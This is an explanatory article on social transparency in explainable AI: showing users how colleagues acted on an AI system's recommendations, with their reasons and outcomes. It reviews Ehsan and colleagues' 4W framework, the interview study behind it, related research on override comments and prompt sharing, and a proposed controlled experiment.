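# Social transparency: showing how other people used and judged an AI system

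## What social transparency adds to explanations of an AI system

Social transparency is a proposal for explaining artificial intelligence (AI) systems in workplaces by showing users how other people acted on a system's outputs, with their reasons and results. A salesperson who receives a recommended price from an AI tool would also see what colleagues did with similar recommendations, why they did it, and whether the customer bought. The idea belongs to explainable AI, the research field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Most work in that field draws explanations from the model itself. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the Georgia Institute of Technology and IBM Research, argued that this approach is too narrow.

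The paper opens with the example of a seller at a cloud software company who has to prepare a bid for a major financial institution. The company has built and extensively evaluated an AI tool that recommends prices based on many factors. The seller wonders why the recommendation deserves trust and checks the accompanying explanations, which include visualizations of the model's decision process and a description of how the algorithm reached the price. The explanations look sound, so the seller bids at that price, but the client accepts a competitor's bid instead.

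The seller may not have known that the client had an internal budget limit, that a regulation outside the model's scope applied, or that a pandemic had changed the market. Other sellers who had dealt with such recommendations might have known, and the seller could have learned from a record of how they handled them. Ehsan and colleagues based the story on incidents their interviewees described, but it is an illustration, and they don't say which of these reasons lost the bid. One lost bid also doesn't prove that the price was bad, since a tool that aims for the best average profit will recommend some prices that lose. The story does show that a seller can need knowledge that no account of the model contains.

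A technical explanation accounts for a model's output using information from the model itself, such as the features that weighed most or a confidence score. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) retell the lost bid to compare a technical explanation with social transparency for the same recommendation. The technical explanation shows Aziz, a software seller, the top features behind the suggested price: sales quota goals, comparative prices for other clients, and costs. Social transparency would have added that more than 65% of his peers had rejected the tool's price, and that one colleague, a director named Jess, had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic.

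Recording colleagues' decisions requires no access to the model's internals. Ehsan and Riedl therefore recommend such records for large language models, which companies often run on their own servers, where outsiders cannot inspect them. The records do not make the model itself easier to understand.

### The argument for a wider notion of explanation

Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to a why-question. A seller using a decision tool to prepare a bid mainly wants to know "why should I accept this?" and only secondarily why the model produced one number and not another. A full answer to the first question depends partly on facts about the organisation and its clients, such as how well the tool has worked with similar clients, whether this client's budget has shrunk, and whether management tolerates a discount. The model's data cover at most some of these facts, so a display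 that covers only the model leaves out part of the answer, even when the model is highly accurate and the display describes it perfectly.

The paper cites the disappointing record of technical explanations as evidence that what they leave out is substantial. In one study it reviews, saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image that most influenced a classifier, gave people very little help in evaluating the model. In another, data scientists frequently misused popular interpretability tools. Other researchers found that explanations led users to trust a system too much. These findings are good reasons to look for something else, but they are not evidence that colleagues' records would do better.

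A sceptic can also accept the whole argument and still deny that the records explain the AI. On this view they are decision support or knowledge sharing, both of which companies had long before AI. Jess's comment about the pandemic contains nothing about how the tool arrived at its price, and would be just as useful if the price came from a printed list. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which brings social science research on explanation to AI, would class the comment as a justification, which tells people why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone or anything reached it. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) is stricter. It reserves "explanation" for the actual reasons behind a decision and objects to methods that persuade people a system is good without making its mechanism any clearer.

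Ehsan and colleagues define explainability broadly, as the ability to answer the why-question, so they count records of how co-workers used an AI system as part of explaining it. They argue that what a company has in practice is software together with the people who use it, which they call a human-AI assemblage. Users make sense of the assemblage's decisions partly through who uses the software and under what rules. Ehsan and colleagues concede that organisational context seems at first glance to have nothing to do with explaining an AI system, and the connection surprised many of the people they interviewed. In their view, this impression comes from treating the algorithm alone as the thing to explain, which would exclude co-workers' records.

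That reply depends on how "explanation" is defined, and *Position* (2026), a critique of the foundations of explainable AI, reports that researchers still have no consensus on this. Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, had argued that a single definition was neither feasible nor desirable at that stage. Existing usage gives the broad view some support. Gilpin and colleagues, in *Explaining Explanations* (2018), treat "why" and "why-should" as the two why-questions of interest for algorithms. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) argues that a central theme of the field should be people's need to justify their decisions, which doctors and lawyers have with or without software. Explainable AI also includes methods that rationalise a model's output or show the user similar examples without looking inside the model. Anyone who accepts those as explanations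 will find it harder to exclude a colleague's earlier case. Critics who insist that an explanation give the actual reasons for an output would reject many of those methods, along with much of what colleagues' cases provide.

The sceptic seems right about Jess's comment, which is about the market. But the 65% figure is evidence about the tool, or at least about how people who work with it regard its prices. Although the figure doesn't show how the tool works, it is directly relevant to whether to accept the next price.

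A more practical worry behind the dispute over the word "explanation" is that people may trust a system because of who endorses it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review that treats justification as a type of explanation, warns about such arguments from authority. If a medical system's makers advertise that the best physicians in the country contributed to it, doctors may adopt it without learning its strengths and limits. A bare note that a director accepted the AI's price could have the same effect. Jess's entry is more useful because it includes a reason, and a reader can check whether that reason applies to the client at hand. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that designers may want to separate the two kinds of material on the screen, with the account of how the AI reached its output in one place and the organisational context, which may support the output or caution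 against it, in another. It then matters much less which of the two is called an explanation.

### When to follow the AI

Both kinds of explanation should help users decide when to follow the AI. The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the AI is on the case at hand. Calibrated trust is meant to prevent both over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right).

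| | User follows the AI | User rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Good decision | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Good decision |

Raising or lowering trust overall is not the same as calibrating it. If a tool is right in 80 cases out of 100, a user who always follows it makes 80 good decisions and over-relies 20 times. Another user hears that the tool is 80% reliable and so rejects 20 recommendations at random. On average, this user follows 64 right recommendations and rejects 4 wrong ones, making 68 good decisions, 12 fewer than the first user, with 16 cases of over-reliance and 16 of under-reliance. To do better than 80, a user needs information that separates the wrong recommendations from the right ones, such as news that this client's budget has collapsed, rather than a general impression that colleagues dislike the tool.

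Ehsan and colleagues hope that social transparency can guard against both over-reliance and "AI aversion", people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. These aims conflict to some extent, because a list of the AI's past failures may make a user less over-reliant but also cause aversion.

*Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan's article in The Gradient, describes an AI system that a technology company built to help security analysts manage firewalls, in particular to find network ports that people had opened and forgotten to close. The system was accurate and explained its decisions, but almost nobody used it. The team's director assumed that it needed better models and better explanations. After interviewing, surveying and observing the people involved, Ehsan concluded that the analysts ignored the system because that was the safest course. They, not the AI, would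 suffer if it was wrong, and they had no legitimate way to contest its output. They wanted a record of how their peers, who also had something to lose, had dealt with similar recommendations.

The company then added a version of social transparency, and Ehsan reports that engagement rose steeply. The analysts had needed to feel less alone in a risky decision more than they had needed another fact about the case, which distinguishes this story from the lost bid. The evidence is thin because Ehsan gives no figures and does not report whether the analysts' decisions improved. Greater use of an accurate tool probably means less under-reliance, but analysts who feel safer following the AI will also feel safer following it when it is wrong.

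### Origins in research on cooperative work

Making people's activity visible to one another was studied in research on how people work together through computers before it was applied to AI. In *Social Translucence* (2000), written at IBM, Erickson and Kellogg illustrate the principle with a door in their building that opened from a stairwell into a hallway and could hit anyone coming the other way. A sign asking people to open it slowly had little effect. They give three reasons why a glass window in the door works better. People notice a human figure more readily than a printed sign (visibility). Once they know someone is there, they follow the ordinary rule against slamming doors into others (awareness). Even someone who did not care about hitting others would open the door carefully, because the other person knows that they have seen each other (accountability).

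Erickson and Kellogg chose the word "translucent" over "transparent" because people behave differently depending on who is watching. In an election, voters should not have to answer to others for their votes, but the people who count the votes should answer to everyone. Their paper also includes an earlier example much like the lost bid. One of them had interviewed accountants about a proposed database of their company's internal documents, and the accountants wanted the documents so they could find out who had written them. One accountant said that someone preparing a proposal for Exxon would want to talk to people who had already worked with Exxon and knew the politics and history that reports usually leave out.

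*A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) describes in detail what two to five people need to know about each other when they share an on-screen workspace, such as a whiteboard. It organises this knowledge by questions: who is there, what they are doing and where, and, for past events, also how and when things happened. The goal behind a current action comes under "what", and there is no separate heading for "why". Ehsan and colleagues use similar headings in their record, who did what, when and why, and they regard the added "why" as the core of explanation.

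The term "social transparency" comes from Stuart, Dabbish and colleagues (2012), in *Social transparency in networked information exchange*. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises their framework, which separates three things a network can reveal: who is exchanging information (identity transparency), what has happened to the information (content transparency), and what people do in their exchanges (interaction transparency). Earlier work had dealt mainly with people who interact directly. Stuart and colleagues added the onlooker, who can watch an exchange without taking part and infer, for example, what a community regards as normal.

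Stuart and colleagues described features, already common in online networks, that let an onlooker see how people dealt with each other. In Ehsan and colleagues' AI version, the onlooker sees how a person responded to a recommendation. The main aim shifts from smoother cooperation to helping the next user understand the AI and make a better decision, although it may also affect cooperation. Each entry also lets the user compare what the software advised with what a person then did, which a glass door or a shared whiteboard does not.

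Unlike ordinary workplace knowledge, that comparison can go out of date when the AI system changes. Companies update their models, and some models adapt with use, so a colleague may have rejected a price last year that the tool would no longer recommend. Ehsan and colleagues advise designers to flag such changes when they show past decisions.

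## What the record contains: who did what, when and why

The contents of a social transparency record came out of four workshops that Ehsan and colleagues ran with 21 people from eight technology companies, who used AI systems or had a stake in them. The workshops started from written scenarios in cybersecurity, hiring, healthcare and sales, in which someone has to decide whether to accept an AI recommendation. The participants sketched screens for these situations and discussed what they would want to know about other users of the same system. They soon asked who else had received recommendations and what had happened to those people. Their requests eventually came down to four items, which they named the 4W: who did what with the AI's recommendation, when, and why. They wanted the "why" to be free text, which could capture the nuances of a decision.

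Ehsan and colleagues then drew a screen for a sales tool, because even participants who didn't work in sales found a pricing decision easy to follow. The screen had no working software behind it. They used scenario-based design, in which people react to a story about a system before anyone builds it. They could therefore pick the past cases and write the comments themselves, which a company with a working tool cannot do.

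### The screen

The user plays a seller pricing access-management software for a client called Scout Inc. The first block shows the AI's recommended price of $100, with a technical explanation modelled on real pricing tools.

A second block shows how many teammates had received the recommendation and how many of them sold at the recommended price. If ten colleagues received it and three sold at that price, the other seven may have offered a discount, or offered the recommended price and lost the sale. The sales count alone therefore can't establish the share of peers who rejected the price, which is how Ehsan and Riedl read it.

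The remaining three blocks each show one past case. Each block records whether a colleague accepted or rejected the AI's price and whether the sale succeeded. It also gives the colleague's name, profile picture and job title, a comment explaining the decision, and the date. After four pilot studies, Ehsan and colleagues chose to show three cases, as a compromise between offering variety and overloading the user. The pilots also showed that the whole screen was too cluttered to take in at once, so the interviewers revealed it block by block and explained it as they went, which is help a seller at work would not have.

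### What each W contributes

Ehsan and colleagues showed the screen to 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems, eight of them sellers, and asked them to rank the four items by importance for the decision. On a scale where 1 is the most important, the mean ranks were 1.90 for "what", 1.97 for "why", 3.03 for "who" and 3.10 for "when". "What" and "why" clearly ranked above "who" and "when", by a full rank, but the differences within each pair are tiny. If one interviewee who had put "what" just ahead of "why" had swapped them, the two would have tied, and the same holds for "who" and "when". The order stayed the same when the interviewees ranked the items for their own line of work.

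"What" came first largely because people wanted to read it first. Several interviewees described it as a snapshot that helped them decide whether the outcome was interesting enough to go on to the comment. One cybersecurity interviewee wanted a very short summary of the outcome, with the reason available on request. The interviews may have encouraged this order, because they showed the summary of outcomes before any comments.

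**What.** A user can infer something about the AI's track record from a colleague's action together with its outcome, but how much depends on the combination. In the pricing case, with a colleague who either offers the recommended price or goes below it, the possibilities are these:

| | Sale made | Sale lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Offered the recommended price** | The client would pay it, and might have paid more | The price may have been too high, or the client had another reason to refuse |
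| **Offered less** | The client would pay the lower price, and might have paid the recommended one | The recommended price would almost certainly have failed too |

When a colleague's discount succeeds, it reveals little about whether the client would have paid more. Jess, the director in the scenario, sold at a loss to a client who might have paid $100. A failed discount is more informative, because a client who refused the lower price would probably have refused a higher one too.

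The recorded action can also be ambiguous. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a hospital alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode the alert 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared. In 650 of those cases, they chose a reason such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient first. Most of these users were postponing a decision, but a colleague who saw only "rejected" would think they had disagreed with the advice.

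A colleague's comment explaining why they chose a price sometimes shows whether a different price would have worked, which the outcome alone does not. If the colleague writes that the client could not approve more than $85, the reader can infer that $100 would have failed. Interviewees also used comments to learn what the company tolerates and to find grounds for rejecting the AI's advice. However, the stated reason may be untrue, or may not be why the writer acted. For example, a seller who cut the price to meet a quota can still write about the client's budget. Interviewees warned that reasons vary in quality, and they wanted someone to standardise them and keep confidential details out.

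Some interviewees valued the name in the record mainly as a way to find the person and learn more about what happened. Others cared more about job title and experience, which they used to decide how much weight to give a judgment. But a title does not show how often the person has been right or whether they know this kind of client. Some interviewees feared that names and pictures would bias readers. Most salespeople welcomed full visibility, but many people from healthcare and government services had concerns. Several interviewees suggested hiding names.

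**When.** The date helps a reader judge whether a case is still relevant and which of several cases to give the most weight. The pandemic behind Jess's discount was still going on during the interviews, and the date let readers see at what point she made her decision. The date doesn't show what has changed since then. Its low rank probably understates its importance in a working tool, where entries would pile up over years.

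### From a decision to an entry

In an invented example, a pricing tool recommends $100 per licence for a hospital group in March, and Ruth, the seller, offers $82. The tool can automatically log her name, the date, both prices, the client's details and the model version. It cannot log her reason this way, so it opens a text box, where she types that the client's budget is frozen until July and that Karen Lim in its finance department cannot sign for more than $85. The client accepts in April. The tool can add that outcome only if it has access to the company's sales database, and until the outcome is added, the entry lacks the part interviewees most wanted to see.

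Ruth's comment is better than many that real systems collect. Hospital prescribing software has long asked doctors who override a warning to give a reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors had to pick from a menu. For 37.7% of overrides they picked the option that gave no reason, and for another 43.3% they picked "physician approved override", which explains nothing. They typed free text for less than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". The alerts followed fixed rules and were very frequent, mostly about duplicate drugs, so a tool that sellers consult only for important bids would probably collect better comments.

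A trial at Stanford Hospital gives a more hopeful figure. Alerts based on an AI score of a patient's risk of deteriorating prompted doctors and nurses to meet, assess the patient and document their conclusions. Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, collected 778 free-text comments from the trial and discarded 153, about a fifth, as uninformative. People may write better reasons when they have just discussed a case, but the two settings differ in too many ways for the comparison to show this.

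Choosing a reason from a menu takes less effort than typing one, but menus offer only the reasons their designers foresaw. Some users of the blood-pressure alert typed that they disagreed with the recommendation or that the patient could not tolerate the drug, neither of which the menu covered. Even when the reason for an override is clear, it may be a bad one. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the Riyadh overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate, but only 16 of 37 for alerts about new drug allergies. A colleague's decision to ignore the software is therefore weak evidence that the software was wrong.

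Ehsan and colleagues suggest checking entries after people write them or designing the form to prompt better ones. Where nobody has given a reason, they suggest linking the decision to a relevant guideline or document. In Ruth's case, a check should at least remove Karen Lim's name. People do put sensitive details in comment boxes. For *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had to filter out comments that appeared to contain passwords.

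#### Choosing similar cases

In August, a seller named Owen prices the same software for another hospital group, and the tool recommends $104. It also has to select which past cases to show him. A match on product, industry and client size will find Ruth's, but her case is informative because of the frozen budget, which isn't in the data the tool uses for matching. This difficulty is inherent in the proposal, because comments are valuable for containing what the AI's data leave out, and those data are therefore a poor guide to where a comment applies.

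Ehsan and colleagues do not specify how to measure similarity, but they suggest that users could filter the cases, define similarity for themselves or choose the examples they want to see. Their interviewees were willing to make such comparisons. One seller read why a client had previously paid less than the recommended price, judged that the circumstances had since changed, and argued for moving this growing customer closer to the more profitable price. However, filters also let users search for cases that support what they already want to do. If Owen wants to offer a discount, he can adjust the filters until most of the cases on his screen are discounts. A fixed summary of all comparable cases, shown above his selection, would make that harder.

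#### Summarising hundreds of comments

A large organisation collects far more comments than the three that fit on a screen. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in one year, an average of 239 per alert. Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model could condense them. Using 3,919 comments on eight alerts, two physicians and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, summarised the reasons for overriding each alert. Five experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries matched the physicians' on accuracy, at 4.5, and the experts found no invented content. GPT-4 scored higher on completeness, at 3.4 against 2.7, but 3.4 is still close to neutral on whether a summary had missed important topics.

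Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the Stanford comments into categories defined by clinicians. After the researchers refined their instructions and discussed sample disagreements with the model, it agreed with a human coder on 82% of the comments about why a patient was deteriorating and 83% of those about what staff did. Agreement was much lower when the researchers uploaded the comments as a spreadsheet than when they pasted them in as plain text. Sorting like this would let a pricing tool show, for example, that six of nine discounts in similar cases involved a client's budget.

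The Vanderbilt summaries were for the specialists who maintain the alerts, who mostly need to know the common complaints, but Owen may need to know about a rare one. If only one colleague out of 200 mentioned a regulation that applies to his client, a summary of the main reasons will probably omit it. A tool can reduce this risk by keeping the original comments searchable beneath the summary, with their dates and authors.

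#### Marking old entries

By August, Ruth's reason no longer applies, because the budget freeze ended in July. Some reasons stop applying and later become valid again. Clinicians at Vanderbilt dismissed a flu vaccination alert with the comment "out of season", which is a good reason in June but not in October. Sorting entries by age would not show which reasons still apply, so the form could ask the writer how long the reason is likely to hold.

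The model may have changed as well. The tool can easily label each entry with the version that produced the recommendation, but Owen doesn't know how version 4 differs from version 5. If the tool has kept the data on Ruth's client, it can run the current model on her case and show him the new result. If the model now recommends $88, most of Ruth's disagreement with the tool disappears, and her discount gives Owen no reason to distrust the recommendation of $104.

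| | Stored | Shown to Owen |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Ruth's name, job title and team | Ruth, senior seller |
| **What** | Recommended $100, offered $82, sold in April | Offered 18% less than recommended; sold |
| **When** | 3 March, model version 4 | March, under an earlier version; the current one would recommend $88 |
| **Why** | Ruth's full comment | Client's budget frozen until July; could not approve more than $85 |

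The finished entry gives Owen little evidence about whether $104 is the right price, but it gives him a reason to ask his client whether its budget has been frozen too.

Several interviewees, mainly data scientists, wanted to train the AI on the comments so that it would learn from what colleagues knew. That could improve the recommendations, but it could also lead sellers to count the same fact twice. For example, a seller might read about a client's budget freeze and take another 15% off a price that the model had already lowered for that reason. To prevent this, the tool would have to mark which comments the model had already been trained on.

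### Language models and shared workspaces

Records of colleagues' decisions are not a standard part of AI transparency. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked 400 users, builders and policymakers about 13 transparency features for generative AI. The features came from the research literature and the researchers' own discussions, and included confidence indicators, source citations, independent audits and privacy policies. None of the 13 shows how other users dealt with an AI system's output.

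Keeping a 4W record for a language model, as Ehsan and Riedl recommend, is harder than keeping one for a pricing tool. Each seller using the pricing tool receives a price and either offers it or does not. Someone who asks a chatbot for a contract clause may keep one sentence, rewrite another and delete the rest, and a colleague who words the request differently will get different text. A useful entry would need to include the prompt and probably the edits too.

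*Show Me Your Prompts!* (Joshi and Yeh, 2026) describes two existing designs that share prompts. One gives people who write code together a history of each other's prompts, and the other is a public library where teachers build on one another's prompts for classroom hints. In the paper's own experiment, on shared documents, sixteen people worked in pairs who already knew each other. They took turns writing short persuasive essays with an AI assistant and watching their partner write. They tried four versions of the editor. The first showed the partner nothing about the use of AI, as in Google Docs and Overleaf. The second marked the passage as AI-generated. The third also showed the prompt and the original text once the writer had accepted the result. The fourth showed everything live, including the typing of the prompt.

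The version that revealed the prompt after acceptance ranked highest overall, and all 16 participants placed it first or second. Participants also understood their partner's thinking far better when they could see prompts. The median rating for understanding was 6 out of 7 with prompts shown after acceptance and 7 with everything shared live, compared with 3 for the bare label and 2 when nothing was shown. Live sharing made some writers feel watched, however. One participant saw a partner ask the AI to make a paragraph more persuasive and then used the same request. Another thought the bare label made matters worse because it raised doubts about a passage without offering a way to resolve them.

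These are preferences from a small study, and Joshi and Yeh did not measure whether the essays improved. Compared with the 4W, the shared prompt covers what a colleague asked the AI to do and only part of why. It leaves out the reason for accepting the answer, and the editor kept no record of how well the text later served its purpose. Prompts may still be the practical place to start, because people have already written them. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of how people learn to use generative AI at work, recommends them for this reason. Its participants struggled to pass on what they knew about these tools to people who had not used them, because the outputs were so unpredictable.

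Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models*, argue that social transparency for language models needs a fifth W: which social role and personality people attribute to the model. Their example is a person with depression who treats a chatbot as a psychiatrist, although its designers intended it only for therapeutic support. The user may then trust it with questions about medication that it should not answer. Under the proposal, users would see which attributions are justified in that setting and which they are making themselves. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a list of suitable and unsuitable roles, with examples, or that software could look for signs of a mistaken attribution during the conversation and warn the user.

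They have not built or tested either method. The fifth W also differs from the other four, which describe a colleague's past decision. The company supplies the list of approved roles, and the warning concerns the user's own beliefs, so neither draws on peers' experience. The fifth W would be more like the others if entries recorded the role in which a colleague had used the model. A lawyer might then see that others had relied on it to find weaknesses in a draft but not to state the law.

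Companies could also try having AI infer this information instead of asking employees to write it down. Some already use AI systems that search documents and other work data to infer, for instance, which employee knows about a given topic. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on such systems and compares them to a mirror that both reflects and distorts. An employee whose expertise leaves few traces in documents may be missing from the results, and colleagues will not notice the omission. The review therefore argues that employees need to know how the system operates within their organisation and what its use leads to over time, as well as how the algorithm works. Inference would spare busy people from writing comments. But if a pricing tool inferred from Ruth's emails why she had offered $82, the "why" on Owen's screen would be another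 AI output that he had to decide whether to trust.

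## How colleagues' records changed a pricing decision in interviews

To find out how people might use such records, Ehsan and colleagues showed the Scout Inc. screen to 29 people at six companies. They advertised in company chat channels and then asked volunteers to suggest others. Each participant needed experience with an AI system that several people use. Eight were sellers, who were hard to recruit because they had little time, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare. The video interviews lasted 58 minutes on average.

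The interviewees first described an AI system from their own work, then played the seller. Each saw only the AI's recommended price of $100 and its technical explanation before naming a price to offer Scout Inc. and rating their confidence from 1 to 10. The interviewer then showed them the summary of colleagues' decisions and the three past cases while they thought aloud. They named their three main reactions, good or bad, and then gave a final price and confidence rating. They also ranked the 4W and discussed how the idea might work, or go wrong, in their own jobs.

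| | Before the records | After the records | Who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean price** | $110.7 | $73.8 | 26 of 29 went lower |
| **Standard deviation of prices** | $57.2 | $15.8 | |
| **Mean confidence, out of 10** | 6.4 | 8.3 | 24 of 29 became more confident |

The mean price fell by a third, from slightly above the AI's recommendation to well below it. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the prices were spread, fell by almost three quarters. Ehsan and colleagues took this to suggest that the records helped people price more cautiously and feel more confident in their decisions. By pricing lower, people were being cautious about losing the sale, but not about giving away profit.

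### Crew knowledge and precedent

Many interviewees valued the comments for their "crew knowledge", the informal know-how that a team gains through practice and that the AI's data lacks. Most had called it "tribal knowledge", but Ehsan and colleagues changed the word after discussing it with members of the communities it might offend, and the interviewees agreed that "crew" meant the same. A seller said that no machine could know things like clients' allegiances or the internal projects that affect their budgets. A security analyst pointed out that the same threat can be harmless to one client and serious for another, a difference that a system trained on North American data may miss.

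*You Know What You Will Like* (2026), which compares people's predictions of their own ratings with those of recommender systems, traces the general idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge behind economic decisions concerns particular circumstances and is scattered among individuals, so no central authority can collect it all. A pricing model that learns from a company database has the same limit, and showing colleagues' comments is an attempt to get around it.

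Sellers already consult each other informally. One said his pricing tool gave a confidence level and some "gibberish" for engineers, and that he could use it only because other sellers had told him about the client. With a written record, he could get the same help without knowing whom to ask. Some facts in the comments change too fast, or matter to too few clients, for anyone to build them into a model.

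Past cases also let people reason by analogy. A designer of cancer-care systems said doctors would want to know which treatments their colleagues had chosen for similar patients. The designer compared the comments to a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists work through a difficult case together. Using an analogy is harder than using a fact, because the reader has to decide which similarities matter.

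Besides informing interviewees, the records reassured them that they would not bear the risk of a decision alone. Most interviewees' employers required them to use AI systems, and contesting a recommendation often meant a time-consuming report and a manual review. A security analyst said that people dread having to admit, after an incident, that they blindly followed the machine. If even one colleague had done something similar, the analyst said, that "distributes the risk". In the pricing scenario, interviewees often said that the discount from Jess, the director, gave them permission to offer one too.

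Permission to reject the AI's recommendations makes it easier to reject good ones as well as bad ones. A seller who fears blame more than lost profit may copy the director's discount for a client who would have paid the full price.

Several interviewees became less confident in the AI and more confident in themselves. One security analyst said that the system goes by the numbers, while the comments added the team's instincts to the analyst's own. This change is reasonable, because someone who learns a relevant fact that the AI lacks should trust its price less and their own more. However, the interviewees rated only their confidence in their own decisions, on a scale from 1 to 10, so the evidence that they lost confidence in the AI comes only from their remarks.

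Ehsan and colleagues sorted what they heard into three levels of context.

| Level | What the records make visible | Effects they may have |
|---|---|---|
| **Technological** | The AI's past recommendations and how people responded | Better-calibrated trust in the AI |
| **Decision-making** | The circumstances of past decisions, including crew knowledge | Better and more confident decisions; less fear of contesting the AI |
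| **Organisational** | What the company tolerates and values, and who knows what | Clearer expectations of the job; accountability; finding the right person to ask |

Jess's entry gives technological, decision-making and organisational context. She rejected the AI's price, her reason was pandemic budget cuts, and her company evidently lets a director sell at a loss to keep a customer. The price and confidence figures measure effects on decision-making, while the evidence for technological and organisational effects comes entirely from what people said in the interviews.

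### Reading the price figures

Of the 29 people, 26 lowered their prices, so the direction of the change is clear, but its size is less certain. Ehsan and colleagues report means and standard deviations without the individual prices, and a few very high first offers could have raised the first mean. If 28 people had offered exactly $100 and one had offered $410, the mean would have been $110.7 and the standard deviation $57.6, which almost matches the reported figures. The real prices were surely more varied, but in this extreme case the typical interviewee would have come down by about $26, not $37, and most of the original spread would have come from one person.

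The study had no control group of people who set a second price without seeing the records. Some interviewees might have changed their price anyway after thinking aloud about the sale and listing their reactions for an interviewer. Everyone saw the same records, which Ehsan and colleagues had written. These leaned towards discounts, since only a minority of the colleagues in them had sold at the AI's price and a director had sold below cost. If the comments had described growing clients who happily paid $130, prices would probably have gone up.

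Nobody can say whether $73.8 was a better offer than $100, because Scout Inc. is an invented client with no true limit on what it would pay. If each licence cost the seller's company $50, lowering the price from $100 to $73.8 would cut the profit on a successful sale from $50 to $23.8. The lower price would then have to win the sale more than twice as often to be worth offering. It might well do so during a pandemic, but the scenario doesn't give enough information to tell.

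The spread of prices may have narrowed because the comments taught the interviewees something true about what such clients could afford, or because the interviewees copied the discounts on the screen. The difference matters because copying can leave everyone wrong in the same direction. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which social influence made people's judgments less diverse, which can make a group as a whole less accurate.

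Higher confidence doesn't show which of the two accounts is right either. People may feel surer because they know more, or because a director's example protects them from blame. The interviewees described both feelings, and the rating scale could not distinguish them.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not designed to measure the effect of social transparency. They call its insights "formative instead of evaluative", meaning that they help to develop the idea and do not test it. In 2024, Ehsan and Riedl summarised the same interviews more strongly, saying that the records helped people calibrate their trust in the AI. The interviewees did say so, but nobody checked whether their trust had moved closer to the tool's real reliability.

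### A controlled experiment

A proper test needs a task with a right answer. Past sales are a poor choice because they rarely show what other prices the client would have accepted. Researchers could instead invent a few dozen clients, give each a hidden maximum price, and pay participants according to the profit they make. For some clients, the AI would lack an important fact, such as a budget freeze at many hospitals until July. The experiment would separately vary whether participants learn that fact and whether they see what colleagues did.

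| | Colleagues' decisions hidden | Colleagues' decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing fact hidden** | Only a second chance to set the price | Prices and results, without reasons |
| **Missing fact shown** | An unsigned note about hospital budgets | The full record, with names and comments |

If the unsigned note raises profits as much as the full record does, colleagues are useful as a source of facts, and showing who did what adds nothing. If prices and results without reasons move participants' offers as far as the full record does, the comments have little effect and copying is the more likely explanation. The second chance to set a price would show how much people change their minds without any help.

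The study should include some clients to whom the colleagues' reasons do not apply, such as a hospital that has already secured its funding. Participants who use the comments as information will keep the AI's price for that client, while those who copy their colleagues will cut it. Some records should also favour a higher price than the AI's, to distinguish good judgment from a general preference for discounts. Participants should rate their confidence each time, so that researchers can see whether it rises only when profits do.

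Such an experiment would not need hundreds of sellers if each one priced many clients under different conditions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists, because recruiting them at market rates is expensive. Their experiment tests whether experts do better with information that the AI lacks, which is one step in the argument for social transparency.

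### Decisions with information the model lacks

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists judged how likely patients were to have certain chest conditions. They always saw the X-ray, but the experiment varied whether they also saw an AI system's predictions, which were based on the X-ray alone, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, including vital signs and laboratory results.

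Access to the history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and a diagnostic standard by 4.0%. The AI's predictions did not reduce the gap on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. Five experienced chest specialists had set the standard after reading the same histories, so part of the gain may reflect shared information rather than better diagnosis. Still, the result is evidence that context outside the model can help professionals.

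*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) found a much larger effect in an artificial task. The researchers asked 752 people to predict whether job candidates would be hired, and paid them a small amount for each correct answer. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit. The AI did not have this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

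Among participants who saw the AI's recommendation without its reasoning, accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points once they had the extra rating, and agreement with the AI fell from 88.7% to 77.3%. This matches the interviewees' accounts of deferring less to the AI and making better use of their own knowledge. The size of the gain reflects the study's design, since Chen and colleagues gave personality fit the most weight in the formula that decided who was hired. Practice may also have contributed because everyone did the rounds in the same order, although participants received no feedback along the way.

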